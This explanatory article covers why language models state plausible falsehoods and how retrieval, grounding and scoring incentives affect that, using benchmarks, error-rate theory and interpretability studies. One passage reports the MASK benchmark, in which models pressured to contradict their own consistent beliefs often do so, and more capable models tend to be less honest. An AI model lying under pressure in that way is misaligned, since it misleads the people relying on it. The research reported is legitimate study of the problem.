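# How search, source grounding and accuracy incentives reduce factual hallucination in language models

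## What factual hallucination is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and they sometimes state falsehoods in the same tone as facts, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots, on 9 May 2025, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, the paper's first author, is a computer scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms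 for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The correct answer was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

Each wrong answer sounds like a thesis from Kalai's field and comes with a university and a year, and ChatGPT even named the right university, so someone who saw only one of them would have little reason to doubt it. Asking again can expose the problem. When the same team asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. Newer models did no better on another obscure question that November. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots, asked what "PGGB" stands for, gave three different wrong answers.

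### What counts as a factual hallucination

A factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the world that a model presents as fact. Plausibility matters because readers can dismiss gibberish themselves. Fiction that a user requested doesn't count because the model doesn't present it as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives nearly the same definition. Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), define hallucination more broadly as any false information that a model outputs.

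Other researchers define hallucination differently, which affects what their tests measure. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call an output a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. They treat the truth of the output as a separate matter, which they call factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

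*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a document stating that Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful to the document, so it is a hallucination in Bang and colleagues' sense but not a factual hallucination. Conversely, a model can faithfully repeat a false document and misinform its reader.

Outdated knowledge is a different problem. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games, the model names Tokyo. It has repeated what was true when its data ended rather than invented an answer, and newer information would correct the error. In their other example, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Newer training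 data would not solve this problem. The model should say that the bookstore does not exist or that it does not know.

When a chatbot makes claims about people, it makes more sense to check them against the facts than against its training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia. A person described falsely is also no better off if the false claim appeared in the training data.

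Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Whether a model has beliefs is contested, so they treat the answer it gives to neutral questions as its belief, provided that answer stays consistent when they ask again. They then pressure the model to say something else and compare the two answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), which is decent evidence that accuracy and honesty are distinct. By their rules, a model that answers inconsistently has no belief on the matter and so cannot lie about it. DeepSeek's three birthdays fit that description well, since they look like guesses rather than attempts to hide a date the model knew.

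### Where a model's answers come from

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The DeepSeek model in the birthday test has about 600 billion. Developers set a model's weights in two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that came next more probable. This teaches the model spelling, grammar and many facts, since a good prediction of the word after "the capital of France is" depends on a fact. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns from examples of fluent language to produce more of it. Developers call the result a base model, and it can already serve as a crude chatbot by predicting one word after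 another to build a reply.

In post-training, the second stage, developers train the model further, for instance on people's judgements of which replies are better. They want it to follow instructions, stop repeating common misconceptions and, ideally, express uncertainty when warranted. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

A model's parametric memory is what it has stored in its weights, also called parameters, by the end of training. If a database of dissertations has no entry for Adam Kalai, the failed lookup is easy to notice, but a language model can always produce a next word, even when it hasn't stored the fact. Models are seldom wrong about facts that come up constantly in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday. They are more often wrong about facts that appear there once or never, for largely statistical reasons.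 A model works closed-book when it answers from parametric memory alone, with no search and no documents, as all three chatbots did in the dissertation test. A search-backed model can look up documents or web pages first.

There are three broad defences against factual hallucination: retrieval, grounding and incentives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds relevant passages and places them before the model. Grounding ties each claim in the answer to a passage that supports it. Incentives, meaning what training and testing reward, determine what the model does when it is unsure. A product may have any combination of these. One chatbot may find the right page and then misstate it, while another has no search but reliably admits when it doesn't know. Bang and colleagues note that abstaining prevents a false answer without adding any knowledge. Even with retrieval, which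 does add knowledge, the model still needs a way to handle a search that finds nothing.

### SimpleQA and its corrected version

To find out how often a model hallucinates, researchers need questions with known answers. The most widely used set for closed-book testing is SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short questions built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One asks which woman the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

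Human annotators wrote the SimpleQA questions and linked a web page supporting each answer. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, which mostly keeps outdated knowledge from affecting the results. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team kept only questions on which the two agreed. To make the questions hard, writers also kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This selection limits what a SimpleQA score shows about everyday use, because a model that gets 60% of these questions wrong will get far fewer ordinary questions wrong.

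Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. Naming Weghorst but adding that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, so not every incorrect reply is a confident falsehood. The grading seems sound, since Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with only two of the grades. They also had a third annotator answer a sample of 1,000 questions, and from this they estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, mostly because they are ambiguous or because reputable sources conflict.

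In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google corrected further problems with SimpleQA. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example, and more than half of its answers were dates or people's names. The team removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, rebalanced the topics, and checked the answers against conflicting sources. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their pages. They set a tolerance for numerical answers, so a model can now pass if it puts the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 when the reference answer is 8,282. Then they filtered again for difficulty, which left 1,000 questions. Average scores barely changed, because removing faulty questions made the test easier and the last filter made it harder.

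SimpleQA Verified tests only parametric memory. Models with search tools score close to 100%, according to Haas and colleagues. Closed-book scores have risen quickly, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for the next version, Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). A low score can mean either that a model failed to recall a fact or that it never saw the fact in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reduces this ambiguity with a closed-book test in which Wikipedia supports every answer, so the model has probably seen the fact.

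### Three ways to count errors

There are several ways to combine the three grades into one score, and they can rank models differently. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The error rate is the share of all its responses that are wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are either wrong or abstentions.

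The table shows two imaginary models, A and B, each given 100 questions. It also shows two real OpenAI models, with the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published.

| Model | Correct (accuracy) | Wrong (error rate) | Abstained | Wrong as a share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 24 of 30 = 80% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 of 60 = 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26 of 78 = 33% |
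| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75 of 76 = 99% |

Model A has higher accuracy and a lower error rate than B, but it scores much worse on the third measure because it guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer, while B abstains on half of those it cannot answer. On the same 100 questions, A is the safer choice, with 24 false answers against 30. B would be safer if the questions were so obscure that neither model could answer any of them and each kept guessing at the same rate. A would then give 80 false answers and B 50. Questions about little-known people come close to that situation.

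o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, at 24% to 22%, so a leaderboard that reported only accuracy would rank it first. But it also gives almost three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for their 2026 paper and found the same pattern. o4-mini had an accuracy of 20.6% and an error rate of 76.8%, compared with 16.0% and 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A model that abstains on every question has an error rate of zero but is useless. The third measure is the easiest to misread. Model A has a "hallucination rate" of 80%, but it answered only 24 of 100 questions incorrectly. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five incorrectly has a rate of 100%, the worst possible score. The least misleading practice is to report all three counts (correct, wrong and abstained), so that readers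 can calculate any of the measures.

SimpleQA's designers preferred to combine accuracy with a fourth figure, the share of *attempted* questions that a model answers correctly. Using that figure can also change how models rank. Among the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth on accuracy, at 19.2%, but second on attempted questions, at 54.1%, because it attempted only about a third of the questions.

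How often a model declines to answer depends partly on how the tester words the request. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the research group's own runs of the test. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models it re-evaluated. This change makes the accuracy figures a fairer comparison of what models have stored, but the figures are no longer very useful for judging what a model does when it is unsure how to answer a user's ordinary question.

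### Scoring longer answers

All of this assumes one question and one answer. But a chatbot asked about a person usually replies with several paragraphs, and Wei and colleagues point out that a long reply can contain dozens of factual claims. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, count a reply as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long replies. The usual solution is to split the reply into atomic claims, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time, and report the share that pass. FActScore, a 2023 measure, works this way.

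ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation contains at least three such claims: that Kalai earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, that he finished it in 2002, and that his dissertation had the title given. Only the first is true, so the answer scores one out of three, whereas SimpleQA would mark the whole answer incorrect. A biography with 38 true claims out of 40 scores 95% despite containing two false ones. A plain count also gives a wrong graduation year the same weight as an invented criminal conviction, and a model can raise its score by padding a reply with safe, obvious statements. Checkers may also disagree about vague claims, such as whether someone was "a leading figure" in a field. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also do well in long replies.

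## Why facts about little-known people are poorly learned

A language model can spell words correctly in new sentences because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model work out another person's. Career details are a little more predictable. A cardiologist probably works at a hospital, but a model can find out which hospital, or when she started there, only from a source that mentions her.

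Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with pairs of statements. Anyone who has learned how English spells "greetings" can see that "Greatings" is wrong. But nothing in the wording of "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" and "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" shows that, in their example, the first is false and the second is true.

Counting letters follows a simple rule, unlike recalling birthdays, but models can still get it wrong. When the same team asked a DeepSeek model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. The model processes text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than in letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. A better model can therefore fix the counting error, but no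 improvement in the model can supply a birthday that the training text lacks.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition by comparing writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing an answer implicitly involves accepting it over the alternatives, so writing must be at least as hard as judging.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. The language model itself serves as the judge. For each item one looks up the probability that the model would produce it, and counts the item as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of test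 items that this procedure gets wrong. For any pretrained model, the following then holds:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. When the model answers questions rather than writing freely, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

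The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model produces it with a probability above the threshold. In the test, each falsehood has half the threshold's weight, because errors make up half the test and are weighted equally. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The judge can also err by rejecting true statements, which carry twice as much weight in the training text as in the test. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. Little of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are few of them and each receives no more than the threshold, so the rest must go to errors.

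For example, suppose that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and that the model always answers with a date. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%, which doubles to 100%. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, and subtracting it gives a bound of 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

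### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a weather forecaster, whose average forecast should at least match the share of days on which it rains. Their similarly modest condition for a language model is that the share of text above the threshold should be the same in the training data as in the model's own output. A model can meet this condition without having learned anything, for instance by giving every statement the same probability.

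Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If δ were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor could lower the penalty. A model that could still be improved so easily would not have finished training. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Post-training can make a model less calibrated because it optimises for other things.

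### Estimating the unseen from facts that appear once

Using the bound requires knowing how many of the facts that people ask about are missing from the training text. A method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate this from the training text alone.

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people the sample mentions only once. If we set aside one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not cover that person. The mention we set aside is in effect a new draw from the same source, so about 20% of new mentions will be about people the sample does not cover.

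If each draw has probability q of concerning a particular person, the chance that this person comes up exactly once in N draws is Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). Dividing by N and adding up over all people gives the expected share of the sample that consists of one-off mentions, which is the sum of q(1 − q)^(N−1). This sum is also the expected probability that a new draw will concern an unseen person after N − 1 draws. One draw makes little difference in a large sample, so the share of one-off mentions can be used to estimate the chance that the next draw concerns an unseen person. By the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their supplement, an estimate from a billion draws has a 99% probability of being within about 0.02 percentage points of the true value.

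The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, and it leads to a floor on errors. If birthdays are random and independent of one another, training cannot depend on the birthdays the model never saw, so we can treat them as if they were drawn after training. For a person whose birthday is unseen, the judge's expected misclassification rate is one half however it treats the candidate dates, because accepting more dates lets through more false ones and rejecting more makes it likelier to reject the true one. The overall misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the probability of encountering an unseen fact. Doubling this bound gives a floor on errors of about that probability, which the singleton rate estimates.

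With the correction terms included, the theorem in the 2025 paper states that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays |E| is 364. Take a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%. The term 2/364 comes to 0.55 percentage points, and the term for sample size to 0.50. That leaves a floor of 18.9%, less whatever the miscalibration term takes off.

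The version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 has the same constants. The supplement shows that the 35 is 6 ln 300, or 34.2, rounded up, and that the 300 reflects the choice of 99% probability. Both versions also include a result in the other direction, that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate, again with 99% probability, is no more than 13/√N above the singleton rate. The table applies both results to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%.

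| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Floor, before subtracting δ | Error rate that the calibrated algorithm stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 points | 19.4% | 19.9% |

For large training sets, the lower and upper bounds are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. The lower bound is too loose to be very useful when the training set is small.

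The algorithm behind the ceiling memorises every fact it has seen even once and recalls it perfectly, so all of its errors concern facts it never saw. The number of singletons only indicates how many such facts there are. The theorem therefore does not imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong.

The 19% is also an average that weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, so questions about famous people dominate it. If a user asked only about people the training text never covers, a model that always answers would have an error rate close to 100%.

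### What the bound assumes

The theorem describes an idealised case in which the training text contains no false statements and each question has one correct answer, picked at random from equally likely candidates and always worded the same way. It also assumes that the training examples resemble the questions users will later ask and their answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect higher error rates where it fails, where the training text contains errors, or where a fact can be stated in several ways.

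The assumption that facts are arbitrary fits birthdays better than employers or fields of study, which other information about the person can help narrow down. The floor also weakens when there are few candidates. If a question has only nine plausible wrong answers, the term 2/|E| is 22 percentage points, which is enough to eliminate the floor when the singleton rate is 20%. The theorem is therefore most informative about specific details with many possible values, such as dates.

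Repetition does not guarantee accuracy either. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, even though authors and publishers mention the titles of books and articles in many places, which should make errors fairly rare. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Such causes can raise the error rate above the minimum given by their theorem.

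The floor on errors assumes that the model is calibrated, so a miscalibrated model can fall below it. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but the model always replies "I don't know". All of the model's output then lies above the threshold and none of the training text does, so δ is 1, its largest possible value, and the floor falls below zero. The model is thoroughly miscalibrated but makes no errors. Miscalibration does not by itself prevent errors, though. A model that answered "3 July" with complete confidence for every unseen person would also have a very large δ and would nearly always be wrong.

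Adding many "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text does not remove the theorem's floor on errors, because the theorem already allows for such replies. A calibrated model learns to abstain on a given question about as often as its training text does, rather than when the model itself lacks the fact.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of calibrated base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates.

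They accept that some questions are beyond any computer in practice, and cite Xu and colleagues for evidence that AI systems make errors on computationally hard problems. But a model does not have to give a false answer to a hard question. If a user asks it to decrypt a message without the key, "I don't know" is a valid reply.

The counterexample refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate. It is less informative about chatbots, since nobody would want one that could answer only a fixed list of questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

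These results are compatible because a model that has to cover everything true will make errors, while one that may decline to answer can avoid them. The theorems do not establish the answer to the practical question of how many answers about little-known people a model would have to withhold to avoid inventing any. That number depends largely on how well the model can tell which people it knows about and on whether training rewards it for abstaining.

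### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether singletons and hallucination rise together. They use "monofact" to mean a fact that appears exactly once in training. They first tested bigram models, which are very simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. Each training example came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, and a film's title, director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, controlling how often facts repeated, then had it generate 10,000 new statements and counted the false ones.

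As the share of singletons went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%, so it was about half the singleton rate. The theorem allows for this gap because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons. But the gap means that one cannot infer a model's hallucination rate directly from its training data. Miao and Kearns treat the inequality as a guide and do not test it strictly, because the exact relationship varied between models and data sets.

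They then fine-tuned four neural networks, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, field of study, job title and employer. Singletons made up between 15.5% and 99.8% of the facts, depending on the training set. The models learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts better when the training set had fewer singletons.

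The theorem also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns tried this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, the hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucination rate by only 8–10%. The GPT-2 results are probably the better guide to current chatbots, whose design is closer to GPT-2's.

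Even the 40% reduction in hallucination would be of limited help to someone asking about a little-known person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote freely, so the model could lower its rate by writing more often about people it had learned well. When they asked it for particular facts, its error rate stayed near its level before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

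### How many mentions a fact needs

The algorithm in the theorem learns a fact from a single mention. Real models need more, but it is hard to find out how many from ordinary training text, because mentions of a fact on the web are hard to count and a model may have seen the test question during training. Several teams have therefore trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people.

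Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a model on the people's biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. In the basic version, each person had a single six-sentence biography, with the sentences always in the same order. After 540 passes through the text, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

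Varying the text made a very large difference:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested how early in a biography each fact could be predicted from the model's internal state. With a single fixed biography, the employer could be predicted only immediately before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details together, learning, for example, that the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. A question that gives only the name therefore does not lead the model to the employer. Birth dates, which always came directly after the name, were a partial exception,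 with 33% correct. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies, all six facts could be predicted as soon as the model had read the name.

Training repeated each version many times, so a model given five wordings saw each person's facts far more than five times. The table therefore does not show that five mentions are enough. Several wordings are not strictly necessary either. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the practice questions into the main training instead of adding them afterwards, the model reached 86.6% with one biography per person.

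Varied text about well-known people can also help a model learn facts about little-known ones. In another experiment, the team added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the original group with one each. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and then done the same for everyone else. This is encouraging for real models, since the web has plenty of varied writing about celebrities. However, the benefit depended on the added text having a similar form. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not solve the problem.

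The number of mentions matters even when the wording varies. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model stores per parameter. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, in any wording, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. A model with room to spare may still learn every fact after 100 exposures, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it forgets half of them. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters has room for more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. When a large model misses an obscure fact, it is therefore probably because the fact appeared too rarely in training, rather than because the model ran out of space.

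Models learn rare facts much less well when the rest of the training text is full of other rare facts. In a further test, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by up to a factor of 20. When the filler instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, there was no loss. Web text contains many one-off details, such as product serial numbers, which probably hinder the learning of other rare facts in a similar way. Marking the useful text with a special symbol, much like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

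Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model through training on similar biographies. The model first learned which values were common overall, such as which cities people tend to come from. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to connect particular people with particular facts. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training text.

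During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that carry information from a name to where the model uses it. When the researchers gave a new model these connections from an already trained one, the plateau vanished. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, but it slowed the learning of facts about the rarest people.

Before the plateau ended, the model spread its predictions for an unfamiliar person over the common values, which is sensible without information about that person. When it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen.

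Adding the missing people later was difficult. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new individuals, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, and it learned about the new ones more slowly. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop. This is one reason to give a model access to documents instead of training every fact into its weights.

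The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact depends on the variety of the wording, the size of the model and the rest of the training text. The models in these experiments were also tiny by current standards, with 44 million parameters in most of Zucchet and colleagues' runs, so figures like 100 and 1,000 exposures may not carry over to the largest models, though the general pattern probably does. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues of an ordinary large language model, in which each encounter with a fact made it slightly more probable and the gain then faded until the next encounter. If someone appears in two local news stories and a staff directory, the gaps between encounters are very long.

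### What errors in the training text add

Real training text contains many false statements, and base models can reproduce them. Kalai and colleagues leave these errors out of their theorem to show that hallucination would occur even with perfect data. They don't estimate how much the errors add to hallucination, but they note that post-training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can target those because they are widespread and well documented, unlike a wrong graduation year on an old conference page.

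Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite invented biographies 40 times each, and the rewrites sometimes included made-up details, usually different ones each time. Models trained on these rewrites, with each true fact appearing 1,000 times, stored the facts almost as well as models trained on clean text. Scattered errors thus seem to do little harm when the training text repeats the truth often enough. But a little-known person may have only one or two mentions in the whole training text, and if one of them is wrong, there may be too few correct mentions to outweigh it.

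## How a model comes to answer about a person it does not know

Suppose the web mentions Ilse Varnholt, an imaginary Dutch hydrologist, a few dozen times, mostly in conference programmes, and only one page names her university. The university is then a singleton, and a chatbot has probably not learned it. When a user asks for Varnholt's biography, the chatbot can still write fluent sentences about a Dutch hydrologist. Whether it does so or declines depends partly on whether it recognises her name.

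### How a model recognises a name

A model processes a question in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, its internal state, for every word or word fragment. Early layers combine the parts of a name at the name's last fragment. In later layers, components called attention heads copy facts, such as a sport or a university, from that fragment to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

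Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition at that last fragment. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

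For all four kinds of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to a non-existent player called Wilson Brown and to the film title *20 Angry Men*.

The team then changed the strength of these features while the model was running, a technique called steering. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to that feature, it declined far less often. Turning up the "known" feature had a slight effect on average, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

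The "unknown" feature also made the fact-copying heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person. It therefore seems to hinder recall as well as make the model more likely to decline to answer.

### A default towards declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, traced which features influenced which, and tested the results by steering the original model.

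Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". This is a reasonable guess, since a sport nearly always follows those words. Given the question in chat format, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

In the chat version, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to chat-format questions activate this group, so the model tends to decline by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

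Steering mostly confirmed this. Turning up the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Turning them down sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

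### A familiar name without the facts

The default can fail when the model recognises someone but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Some "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. When the team suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer the Karpathy question.

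If Varnholt's biography goes wrong in the same way, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model has seen her name in enough conference programmes to activate the "known name" features weakly.
2. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model begins a biography.
3. The attention heads copy what the model has stored about her, which may be little more than "hydrology" and "Netherlands".
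4. After "She studied at", the model needs a next word. It has no university stored for her, so the universities where Dutch hydrologists typically study become the most probable candidates, and it writes "Delft".

The first two steps are extrapolations from the Karpathy example. The last step resembles what Zucchet and colleagues saw in small models, which spread their predictions for unfamiliar people over common values.

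A model's ability to recognize a person can far exceed its knowledge of them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A simple measure of internal activity, taken before the model answered, separated famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

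Even the smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly, but it did not get all five answers right for any of the 42. The largest model got all five right for 19. The strict grading failed some answers only because the length limit cut them off, but under a more lenient standard the counts were still only 6 and 33. The small models often identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

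The same models almost never declined to answer. In 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. Evidently, not every chatbot declines by default, and developers have to train that behaviour in.

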